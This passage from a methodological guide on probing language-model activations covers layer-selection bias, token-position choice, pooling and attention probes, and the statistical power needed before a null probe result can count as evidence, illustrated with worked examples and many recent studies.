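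Correlation doesn't make any single score more precise, though. If chance raises the scores of all the layers together, the best score can still be well above 0.53. In this example, it exceeds about 0.59 in 5 percent of cases. The corresponding threshold is 0.62 for independent layers and 0.567 for a single layer.

The same bias affects published figures for the best possible layer. Batra and colleagues' 3.00-point gap and the largest gains in Odonnat and colleagues' table both come from choosing the best layer and reporting its score on the same data used to choose it. These figures are probably somewhat too high, which would make the simple rules look slightly worse than they are.

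### Correcting for the choice of layer

**Held-out selection** is the simplest remedy:

1. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets. Keep related examples together, such as all statements about one city.
2. Train a probe at every layer on the training set.
3. Choose the layer with the highest validation score.
4. Score that layer's probe once on the test set and report the result.

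In the example with 40 independent null layers, the layer that scores highest on a validation set with 100 examples per class would average 0.59 on that set and 0.50 on the test set. However, splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each set.

**Nested cross-validation** uses small datasets more efficiently. The researcher divides the data into, say, five outer folds and sets one aside for testing. They then run a second round of cross-validation within the other four to choose the layer and the penalty, retrain the probe with those choices on all four folds, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with a different test fold each time. With 40 layers and five inner folds, this takes 1,000 fits for each penalty value, plus five final ones.

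Di Cicco (2026) applied this kind of selection to 444 programming problems in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. A probe read the hidden state at the last prompt token of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 36-layer model, and predicted whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. Di Cicco randomly split the data 50 times into 80 percent training and 20 percent test data, and each time chose the layer and the penalty by five-fold cross-validation within the training data.

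| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen, out of 50 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average test AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a classifier that used only prompt length. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the activations, the average AUROC was still 0.842. The 0.881 measures the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe, not layer 30 alone. Its reported interval of ±0.008 comes from 50 overlapping splits of the same 444 problems, so it understates the uncertainty about performance on new problems.

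The scattered choices are unsurprising, since the layers' cross-validated AUROCs ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. These results are good evidence that correctness is readable throughout these layers, but poor evidence that layer 30 is special. The study also considered only layers 29 to 36, and the two shallowest were selected 29 times out of 50, so an earlier layer might have done better. Di Cicco justified the restriction by citing Alain and Bengio's finding that separability rises with depth, which need not hold for language models. Nested cross-validation can't make up for this restriction, because it corrects only for the choice among the layers included.

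Acharya and colleagues measured how much selection optimism their correction removed. They divided the words into three folds and chose the layer for each test fold by its scores on the other two. Averaged over models, the highest score across layers exceeded the corrected score by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Each task had about 800 examples, and they tried only 12 layers. For comparison, on a balanced yes-or-no task with 800 examples, the best of 12 independent null layers would exceed chance accuracy by about 0.029 on average.

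They acknowledge that their selection isn't fully nested. With folds A, B and C, the scores on B and C determine the layer when A is the test fold. But the probe tested on B was trained on A and C, so the labels in A influenced the choice. A fully nested version would leave A out until the layer was chosen. The remaining bias is probably small here, because there was little optimism to begin with.

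A permutation test on the maximum checks whether the best score in the sweep could have arisen if no layer carried any information about the label.

1. Run the sweep and record the highest score, $M$.
2. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffled labels at every layer.
3. Repeat the whole sweep, including any tuning, and record the new highest score.
4. Do this $B$ times, giving $M_1,\dots,M_B$, and compute

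$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:M_b\ge M\}}{B+1}.$$

Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlation between layers, so the permutation test accounts for it. If the layers were like those in the example with $\rho=0.9$, the 5 percent threshold would be an AUROC of about 0.59. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of layers, doesn't account for the correlation and would require about 0.62. A best layer with an AUROC of 0.60 would therefore be significant only under the permutation test.

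With 999 shuffles and 40 layers, the full test takes 39,960 additional probe fits, or more with tuning. If the test set is separate from the data used for training and tuning, the researcher can use less computation by keeping the trained probes and shuffling only the test labels. Both versions must preserve the structure of the data. For instance, if every statement about a city has the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels between cities, not between individual statements.

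The permutation test doesn't correct the size of the best score, so reporting how readable a property is still requires held-out data. But choosing a layer on validation data and scoring it on test data can produce a false null when the signal is weak. Suppose one of 40 independent layers has a true AUROC of 0.60 and the others are at chance. With 100 validation examples per class, the highest validation score among the other 39 averages about 0.59, so one of them is chosen about 40% of the time and then scores near 0.50 on the test set. This is less likely in a real transformer, where neighboring layers usually share a signal. Averaging each layer's validation score with its neighbors' before choosing makes use of this shared signal. Plotting the validation scores for all layers shows whether the chosen layer is part of a broad rise or a single spike.

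## Choosing which token position to probe

A layer that works well at one token position may work badly at another. The information a probe can read at a position depends on the tokens before it and on what the attention modules have moved there by that layer.

### How one fact moves through a prompt

Attention is causal, so a probe can't read a city at any layer from a position before the prompt mentions it. At later positions, the layer matters because each layer's attention module reads the other positions as they were after the previous layer. If the model finishes computing at layer 10 of the token "Osaka" that the city is in Japan, the result can reach a later position at layer 11 at the earliest. An attention head at layer 5 could bring over only what the vector at "Osaka" already contained, such as the city's name.

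*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) summarizes earlier work that divided factual recall into three steps. First, the model adds related attributes to the vectors at the subject tokens. Attention then carries subject and relation information to the last token, where attention layers extract the requested attribute. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), the first step happens throughout the early and middle layers, and crucial information about the relation reaches the last position before crucial information about the subject does.

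Much of the evidence comes from attention knockout, in which researchers stop the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over a few neighboring layers at a time, and measure how much the model's probability for the answer changes. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that blocking attention to the subject or relation tokens lowered this probability most in layers 10 to 20. But information about the subject doesn't always reach the last token directly. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some of it had already moved to earlier relation tokens, where the last token could attend to it.

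*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested individual read points in Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, with prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of Osaka is located is". The model has to identify the country but never writes it. Merin replaced the whole vector at the last token of the city's name with the vector from a prompt about a city in another country. At layers 4 to 12, this changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84 percent of prompts.

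That replacement swaps the city along with the country, so it doesn't show that the model had identified the country by then. In a stricter test, Merin replaced only the 24 directions that separate countries, after removing what these directions shared with the embeddings of the city names. This still changed the answer in 79 percent of 1,038 pairs.

At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier identified the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole vector there at any layer through 20 had no effect on the answer. A researcher who probed only the last token would find the country at layers 12 through 20, where the answer does not yet depend on it, and could miss it at a layer where a probe on the city's token works well.

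The best layer also depends on how the researcher combines token positions. In the main study by Batra and colleagues, the best layer was in the early part of the model in 61.1 percent of runs that averaged over all tokens. When they read only the summary token that encoders such as BERT place at the start of the input, the best layer was late in 66.8 percent of runs. A layer sweep using one method is therefore a poor guide to the best layer for another.

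### Positions in the prompt and in the answer

| Where to read | Suitable labels | Common cause of a false null |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of an entity's name | Facts about the entity | The claim about the entity comes later |
| End of the instruction | What the user is asking for | The model gathers the information at a later token |
| Last prompt token | What the model is about to do | Details from earlier in the prompt are faint |
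| Exact answer token | Whether the answer is correct | The researcher picks the wrong token in a long response |
| Mean over all tokens | Labels with evidence throughout the text | A few informative tokens among many others |
| Attention probe | Labels whose position varies | Training doesn't find the informative tokens |

The last token of an entity's name is usually a better position to probe than the first, because a name such as "Osaka" may take several tokens and only the activation at the last can depend on all of them. In chat models, the end of the instruction and the last prompt token are different positions, since formatting tokens normally follow the user's text. The formatting tokens are the same in every prompt, so any differences between prompts in the activations at those positions must come from attention to earlier tokens.

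If the label is whether the model's answer is correct, the researcher can also probe the tokens of the answer itself. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) introduced exact answer tokens for this purpose. These are the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring the text that follows. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford". They used a language model to find these tokens.

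They trained linear probes to predict correctness and used validation data to choose the layer for each token position. The table gives AUROCs for questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), Winobias (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and a math dataset.

| Position | Mistral-7B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
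| Second-to-last generated token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Both models are the instruction-tuned versions. The exact answer token was best in every column, but its lead over the next-best position ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. Orgad and colleagues conclude that information about truthfulness is highly localized in the exact answer tokens. The math results support this well, but for Llama on TriviaQA, the last generated token was nearly as good.

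Orgad and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token at every step, so the prompt already determined the whole response. The lower scores at the end of the question therefore mean that the response's correctness was harder to read there, not that the information appeared only with the answer. If a model instead samples its answers at random, two answers to the same question may differ in correctness. The activations at the end of the question are identical for both, so no probe there can tell them apart.

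A later position isn't always better. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports that the first token of a false passage gives a stronger signal than the tokens after it, while Orgad and colleagues found that the last exact answer token worked better than the first. These results are compatible because the first study labels each token by whether it belongs to a false passage, while the second labels the complete answer as right or wrong, which may not be settled until its last token. Much of the signal can be available early in a long answer. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a detector given the question and the first 5 percent of the answer had an AUROC only 4.9 points lower than when given the whole answer.

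### Two sources of signal at the answer token

A good probe score at the answer token doesn't show that the model has compared the answer with the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 models by blocking attention from all later positions to the important words of the question. This changed the probe's prediction for some answers, which they called question-anchored. They called the rest answer-anchored.

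This classification guarantees part of the result, because the question-anchored group is defined as the cases where blocking the question changed the prediction. Two further experiments are better evidence that the groups differ. When Luo and colleagues replaced the question's subject with one from another question, predictions changed far more often in the question-anchored group. When they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, the probe's outputs changed substantially in that group and stayed about the same in the other.

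In answer-anchored cases, which more often involved obscure subjects and wrong answers, the probe relies on something in the answer itself. A researcher who wants to know whether the model checks its answer against the question should therefore run the answer-only test as a control.

### Averaging over all tokens

Mean pooling avoids choosing a position by averaging the activations over all tokens. For a linear probe, it makes no difference whether the researcher averages the vectors or the probe's scores:

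$$w\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t\Big)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}w\cdot h_t.$$

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses this average score for its basic linear probe. Averaging works well if many tokens carry evidence of the label, but it can hide a signal that occurs at only one token.

Suppose an input has 100 tokens and the probe's score at each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. At one token, the average score is 3 higher for positive examples than for negative ones. The other 99 tokens carry no information. Averaging divides the gap by 100 and the standard deviation by only $\sqrt{100}=10$, so the gap in standard deviations becomes

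$$\frac{3/100}{1/10}=0.3.$$

If the probe's scores for the two classes are normally distributed with equal variance and means $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$. It falls from 0.98 at the informative token to 0.58 after averaging. With 100 test examples per class, even a pooled probe with perfect weights would fail to beat chance at the 5 percent level about a third of the time.

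| Where the signal is | What the researcher scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of 3 at one token | That token | 0.98 |
| A gap of 3 at one token | Mean of 100 tokens | 0.58 |
| A gap of 3 at one token | Highest of 100 token scores | 0.80 |
| A gap of 0.3 at every token | One token | 0.58 |
| A gap of 0.3 at every token | Mean of 100 tokens | 0.98 |

The last two rows show the opposite case, where averaging turns a weak signal at every token into a strong one. Real tokens share some of their noise, which makes averaging less effective. If the noise at any two tokens has a correlation of 0.1, the mean-pooled AUROC is 0.74 for the signal at every token and 0.53 for the signal at a single token.

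The better method also varies with the data. EleutherAI, a research organization, compared mean and last-token probes on Gemma models, using two groups of datasets. Mean probes generally did better on the first group, which includes news topics, product reviews and biographies, while last-token probes generally did better on the second, which came from an earlier study of where individual neurons encode features.

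Taking the highest score instead of the mean can also fail because a probe may not transfer between positions, just as it may not transfer between layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction at the last token, scored every token with it, and kept the maximum. This was worse in every case than reading only the last token. The paper rightly doesn't count this against pooling in general, because the class averages and the noise differ between positions, and it never fitted a direction to all of them.

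### Attention probes

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. For each of its $K$ heads, training finds a query vector $q_k$ that chooses the tokens, a vector $v_k$ that reads the label from them, and a number $r_k$ that favors earlier or later positions. In EleutherAI's version, the score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha_{k,t}\,(v_k\cdot h_t),\qquad \alpha_{k,t}=\frac{\exp(q_k\cdot h_t+r_kt)}{\sum_{s=1}^{n}\exp(q_k\cdot h_s+r_ks)}.$$

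With $q_k=0$ and $r_k=0$, every token gets the same weight and the probe reduces to mean pooling. With a very large $r_k$, nearly all the weight goes to the last token.

In the dilution example, an attention probe can recover almost the whole signal. If $q\cdot h_t$ is 4.6 higher at the informative token than elsewhere, that token gets half the attention weight, the other 99 tokens share the rest, and the AUROC returns to 0.98. This works only if a linear query can distinguish the informative token from the others and training finds that query.

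In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favor of attention probes. They used partial records of the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, to predict which of four answers it would eventually choose. Each attention probe used one layer's activations at every token so far, while the linear probe used a single token. They averaged accuracy over positions in the reasoning and reported the best layer for each method.

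| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.98% |
| Linear probe | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.24% |

Boppana and colleagues suggest that no single token consistently encodes the final answer, because the model updates it at particular tokens. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The attention probe had access to far more activations, and without a mean-pooling baseline, it's unclear how much learning the attention weights helped.

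They also tuned the training settings for the attention probe and used the same settings for the linear one. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 100 reduced the best attention probe's score to only 25.5 percent. On a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, most of the attention probes failed but a few succeeded, which Boppana and colleagues say may reflect unstable training rather than a difference between layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains its attention probe from three random seeds and averages the scores, which should reduce this problem.

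Other comparisons are less favorable to attention probes. EleutherAI found that attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling on the first group of datasets but were not clearly better than last-token probes on the second. Single-head probes had mixed results on the first group. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a single-head attention probe consistently worse than a linear probe with mean pooling at classifying model responses. Its probes took each token's distances to a set of reference points as input instead of raw activations, so the result may not carry over to ordinary probes. The paper's explanation probably applies to them too: when the less common class has few examples, training does little to teach the probe which tokens matter for that class.

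Mean and last-token probes are worth running alongside an attention probe because both are special cases of it. If the attention probe does clearly worse than either one, it was fitted poorly.

### A copied digit that standard probes miss

The last prompt token is the most common place to look for intermediate results, such as a sum that a model needs to solve a problem. Merin tested whether a null result there is good evidence of absence, using a digit that appears in the question, which is much simpler than a sum.

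Each prompt contained four solved math problems, a new problem and "Answer:". A standard probe was trained to predict the last digit of one number in the new problem, then tested on types of problem that weren't in its training data. Standardizing the activations, reducing them to 256 principal components and tuning the probe's penalty avoided the usual scaling problems. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same block of layers up to four times, the probe predicted the digit perfectly at the digit's own token, but its accuracy was at chance from three tokens later onward.

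Merin then made ten copies of each problem that differed only in that digit. There were 137 such families, from 77 problems. For every family, Merin subtracted the average activation of its ten members before training and testing the probe. To see what this removes, write the activation for problem $i$ with digit $d$ as

$$h_{i,d}=m_i+c_d+e_{i,d},$$

where $m_i$ is the part that depends only on the problem, $c_d$ is the digit's usual effect and $e_{i,d}$ is the remainder. With bars for averages over the ten digits, subtracting the family mean gives

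$$h_{i,d}-\bar h_i=(c_d-\bar c)+(e_{i,d}-\bar e_i).$$

The problem's names, wording and other numbers all contribute to $m_i$, which cancels, leaving the effect of changing the digit. The table gives accuracies at the last prompt token; chance accuracy is 0.10.

| Model | Standard probe | Minimal-pair probe | Best single-prompt probe after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.15–0.23 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
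| Ouro-2.6B | 0.14–0.17 | 0.72–0.92, average 0.79 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.12–0.14 | 0.75–0.98, average 0.88 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13–0.27 | 0.58–0.99, average 0.85 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

The ranges cover the layers or loops that Merin read. The minimal-pair probe worked on types of problem it hadn't been trained on, so the digit was clearly present in a form shared across problems, and the standard probe's result was a false null. More training data helped but left a large gap, even though Merin used the test set to pick the best layer for the last column.

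The digit was hard to read because its effect was small. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a problem was 5 to 7 percent of the spread between problems. The problems also varied more than average along the directions that encoded the digit. When Merin replaced the digit with random words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the effect was larger and the standard probe's accuracy rose to between 0.24 and 0.74.

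The minimal-pair probe needs other versions of each test problem, so it doesn't replace an ordinary probe. Ordinary probes work when the prompts hardly vary. On bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe read both numbers at the last token with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00. A null result on varied prompts may therefore be due more to the variety of the prompts than to the model.

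### Why a minimal-pair success doesn't show computation

Merin also added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a park. At the last prompt token of Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the number of benches with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 and their color with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. Neither detail was needed for the answer, so the last token contains traces of the input even when they are irrelevant to the answer.

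These traces can make it look as though the model has computed something. Suppose a problem asks for $a+7$ and only the last digit of $a$ varies. If $a$ ends in 6, the sum ends in 3; if $a$ ends in 7, the sum ends in 4, and so on. A probe that can identify $a$ can therefore predict the sum by relabeling its ten classes, even if the model never does the addition.

Varying both numbers makes the test stricter. If the vector contains only separate copies of $a$ and $b$, a linear probe on it can predict $a+b$ no better than the same probe on the digits. Merin calls this accuracy the copy ceiling. Higher accuracy shows that the model has combined the numbers in some way, but a general mixture could make $a-b$ just as readable as $a+b$. Merin therefore compared matched addition and subtraction problems to see whether the readable result changed with the required operation.

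In Ouro-1.4B, one intermediate result passed both tests just before the model wrote the last digit of its answer. It accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance left after removing the copies and the answer, and Merin couldn't tell it apart from the answer with a copied number added back. It was also unclear whether the model used it.

### Tasks encoded at several positions

Information that a probe can read at one position may go unused there because other positions also carry it. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five solved examples of a task, such as putting a word in capitals or giving its opposite, followed by a new input. They tried to identify which of eight tasks the prompt contained by assigning each activation to the task whose average activation was nearest. The table gives accuracy in percent, with chance at 12.5.

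| Position | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the final example | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Separator | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First token of the new input | 62.5 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

The layer affects the probe's score at only one of the three positions, the first token of the new input. The perfect scores at the end of the final example are weak evidence that the model represents the task. That token is part of an output, and a probe can easily tell a capitalized word, a number and "positive" apart without any such representation.

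Cheng and Zhang then replaced the vector at the last token of the final example with the average vector from another task. The model did not switch to that task at any of the 28 layers. When they replaced the vectors at all the output tokens of the examples at layer 8, the model switched in 94 percent of trials for one compatible pair of tasks, but the average over all 56 pairs was only 16.7 percent. They conclude that the model encodes the output format across the examples. This fits their finding that adding a period to the capitalized outputs was enough to prevent a switch.

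### How the prompt's wording changes the direction

Even at a fixed layer and position, the direction a probe finds may depend on the wording around the text of interest. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied difference-in-means probes meant to show whether a model represents that it is being tested. These probes compare prompts that announce a test with prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical.

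With mean pooling, two directions computed from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.3749. Mean pooling includes the tokens of the framing itself, so the wording could have affected these figures directly. But reading only the last token gave similar results, 0.9835 for the same pair and 0.3520 for different pairs.

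A difference of this size can produce a false null. If the noise is equal in all directions, a probe with a cosine similarity of 0.375 to the correct direction keeps only 37.5 percent of the gap between the classes. A gap of 3 standard deviations shrinks to 1.1, and the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.79. A weaker signal could become indistinguishable from noise.

The framing also changed conclusions about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs of framings and negative for 15. Four models are too few to estimate such a correlation well, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families.

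Testing more tasks with one pair of framings would barely help. Noël estimated that, with a single pair, real differences between the models accounted for a fraction of 0.018 of the variation in scores. An unlimited number of tasks would raise this only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.541. For a null result, too, testing a few different wordings is likely to be more informative than testing many more examples of one wording.

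## What a null result does and does not rule out

Suppose a linear probe for truth scores 51 percent at layer 12 of a language model, and a researcher concludes that the model doesn't represent truth. This conclusion depends on at least six premises besides the score. The table gives one way each premise can fail and one check for that failure.

| Premise | How it can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|
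| The layer is right | Truth becomes readable only at layer 20 | Probe every layer |
| The token position is right | The information is at another token, or too faint at this one | Probe the token where the information first becomes available |
| The label matches the model's coding | Othello-GPT stored "mine" and "yours", while the probe's labels were "black" and "white" | Recode the label, or split the data by a variable that might flip it |
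| The probe family can read the code | The label is the XOR of two features | Add a modest nonlinear probe |
| Training found a good probe | Massive activations slow the training down | Standardize the activations and train for longer |
| There were enough examples | The signal is too weak for the sample | Plot the score against the number of training examples |

The checks can work against each other, since a nonlinear probe needs more examples than a linear one.

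Even if all six premises hold, the result is only about what a probe can read. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, meaning behavior that survives small changes in circumstances.
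- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

A failed probe is evidence against only the first condition, and weak evidence, because Yetman means mutual information, which need not be linearly readable. He also leaves open whether the conditions are necessary, so showing that one fails wouldn't settle the matter. The model's behavior is often better evidence, because a model that reliably sorts true statements from false ones must, by the data processing inequality, carry the information at some position in every layer.

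By itself, a failed probe can show at most that no signal above a certain size was readable at the points tested. That size depends mainly on the number of examples.

### How many examples a probe needs

Assume that the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with identity covariance. Let $D$ be the distance between the two class means, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $N$ the number of training examples, half of them from each class. The best linear classifier projects each example onto the line through the class means and puts its threshold halfway between them. Each mean is then $D/2$ from the threshold, so the accuracy is $\Phi(D/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

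A difference-of-means probe has to estimate that line from its training examples. In each dimension, the average of $N/2$ examples has a sampling variance of $2/N$, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of $4/N$. Over $d$ dimensions, the errors add up to a squared length of about $4d/N$. They are nearly at right angles to the true difference, so the estimated difference has a squared length of about $D^2+4d/N$, and only part of it points the right way. The expected accuracy is about

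$$\Phi\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{D^2+4d/N}}\right).$$

With $D=1$, the $d=4{,}096$ dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and $N=200$ training statements, the error term $4d/N$ is 82, while $D^2$ is 1. The probe gets about 52 percent of new statements right, although the best linear classifier would get 69 percent.

| Training examples | $D=1$ | $D=2$ | $D=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52% | 59% | 79% |
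| 2,000 | 57% | 72% | 95% |
| 20,000 | 64% | 82% | 97% |
| Best linear classifier | 69% | 84% | 98% |

With 200 test statements, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 percent is 3.5 percentage points. The best classifier would clearly beat chance, but the probe with 52 percent accuracy would pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level only about 15 percent of the time. In the other 85 percent of experiments, the researcher would report a null result for a label that is linearly readable. Detecting this probe's advantage 80 percent of the time would take about 3,200 test statements, so training on more examples is usually the better solution.

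Reducing the number of dimensions also helps if it preserves the signal. With the same 200 training statements, a probe restricted to 50 known dimensions would reach 64 percent accuracy if the whole difference between the classes lay within them, but would be at chance if the difference lay outside them. Real activations are correlated and uneven, so these figures illustrate the problem and don't predict the result of a particular experiment.

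### When only some examples carry the signal

Many labels are much easier to read than this. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes that detect which social group a sentence mentions, such as "man" or "woman". They tested six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on gender, race, religion and age. The classes were 8 to 40 within-class standard deviations apart. When every sentence named a group, the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute.

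They then used 300 sentences of which only 30 percent named a group, and gave the others random labels. The AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Most of this drop follows from simple counting. Let $\alpha$ be the share of sentences that name a group. The AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative, and there are three kinds of pair:

- Both sentences name a group, with probability $\alpha^2$. The full distance $D$ separates them.
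- Exactly one does, with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If neutral sentences lie midway between the classes, half the distance separates them.
- Neither does, with probability $(1-\alpha)^2$, and the ranking is a coin flip.

The best possible AUROC is therefore

$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

For a large $D$ and $\alpha=0.3$, the formula gives a maximum AUROC of 0.755. An AUROC of 0.70 here means that the probe identifies the group almost perfectly wherever a sentence names one, although the score looks mediocre. Under the assumptions of Hai and Li, the same limit applies to nonlinear probes.

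If $\alpha$ is small enough, the probe's score becomes indistinguishable from chance. For weak signals, Hai and Li put the smallest detectable share at about

$$\alpha^*\approx\frac{2.05\,(z_1+z_2)}{D\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of test examples, $z_1$ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, and $z_2$ is 0.842 for 80 percent power. With $D=1$ and one sentence in ten carrying the signal, the researcher needs about 2,600 test sentences. Below that number, Hai and Li recommend calling a null result "underpowered" and not treating it as evidence that the model is unbiased.

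The paper's abstract gives this formula without restricting it to weak signals, but none of the signals measured in language models was weak. For those signals, the limit does not depend on $D$. With 300 sentences, about 5 to 6 percent must name a group for the probe to have an even chance of detection. The theory also assumes an ideal probe. On synthetic data, trained probes needed a share 2 to 2.5 times as large, which is equivalent to needing four to six times as many examples under the formula's square-root rule.

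Cross-validation raises the requirement again. The probes for different folds share training labels, so their scores depend on one another and the AUROC varies more than the usual formula for a single held-out test set predicts. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise and found that the null distribution was 1.17 to 1.31 times as wide as the formula gives. A test designed for a 5 percent false-positive rate had a rate of 6.7 to 11 percent. Repeating the cross-validation with five random splits and treating the results as independent raised the rate to at least 22 percent.

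Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4 kept the false positive rate below 5 percent in every valid test, but it also makes null results less informative. With 300 sentences, the smallest AUROC that the test can detect with 80 percent power rises from about 0.58 to 0.62. Recovering the lost sensitivity takes almost twice as many examples.

More powerful probes detected the group less often. Across 72 settings with 300 sentences each, the linear probe detected it in 69, a small neural network in 53 and a kernel method in 46. Someone who ran only the kernel method would have reported false nulls for labels that a linear probe could detect.

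The neutral sentences also show how much a null result depends on the label. Probes trained on random labels stayed at chance, as expected. But when Hai and Li relabeled 160 neutral sentences about professions by whether the profession is stereotypically male or female, linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. Chance performance on the random labels therefore does not imply that the sentences' activations contain no information about gender.

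### Positive controls, planted signals and learning curves

Power formulas require assumptions about the activations. A researcher can avoid some of these assumptions by testing the procedure on a signal known to be present.

A positive control is a property that the model is known to represent, which the researcher probes with the same procedure at the same read point. It should be about as hard to detect as the property in question. Telling questions from commands at the final token is very easy, so a probe's success at it is weak evidence that the same procedure could detect truth.

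A planted signal lets the researcher choose the difficulty. With labels $y_i=\pm1$ and a random direction $u$ of length 1, the researcher replaces each activation $h_i$ by

$$h_i+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,y_i\,u$$

and reruns everything, including standardization and tuning. Repeating this with many directions and several values of $\delta$ shows how often the procedure detects a signal of each size. In the example with 200 training and 200 test statements, it would detect about 16 of 20 signals with $D=2$ and 3 of 20 with $D=1$. A null result for truth would then be fair evidence against the stronger signal and almost none against the weaker one. The activations may vary more along some directions than others, so the researcher should measure $\delta$ in standard deviations along $u$. Planted signals are linear by construction, so they can't test whether the label has the right coding.

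A learning curve plots the probe's score against the number of training examples. If the score is still rising at the largest number, the probe needs more data. A flat curve near chance is harder to interpret, because the score may be rising too slowly to detect. In the example with $D=1$, going from 200 to 1,000 training statements raises the expected accuracy only from 52 to 55 percent, which could easily go undetected with a test set of 200.

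*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) is an unusually complete example. It tested whether a language model represents what would have followed from an option it rejects. Gemma-4-31B-it read a description of a small network of states, in which the opening moves A and B led to different branches and rewards, and answered with the letter of the better move. A probe then had to identify, from the activations before the answer, which of two states on the rejected branch led to a reward.

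Sion wrote the prompts in pairs that swapped the roles of these two states but left the model's choice unchanged. The probe combined the activation at the last prompt token with the activations at the names of the states. In the main condition, the prompts differed only after those names, so causal attention made the activations at the names identical in both prompts. Of the activations the probe used, only the one at the last prompt token could differ with the swap.

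In the first attempt, the probe's accuracy was 0.479, with chance at 0.5. In a positive control, the same kind of probe had to identify a state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates. It scored 0.399, well short of the 0.80 that Sion had required in advance, so the null result counted as inconclusive. The control seems to have had too little training data, since its accuracy rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 to 421 and then 852 prompts.

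Sion then added training data and used the positive control to choose a new layer, so that the choice couldn't favor the result of interest.

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| State on the chosen branch | 0.886 | 0.083 |
| Rewarded continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.5 |
| Rewarded continuation of the rejected branch | 0.521 | 0.5 |

The last accuracy had a 95 percent interval of 0.480 to 0.557 and a p-value of 0.18, based on 141 families of related prompts. Because both controls passed, this null result is much more informative than the first. It supports the claim that this type of probe, at layer 40 and the last prompt token, detects at most a small signal about the rejected branch in this condition.

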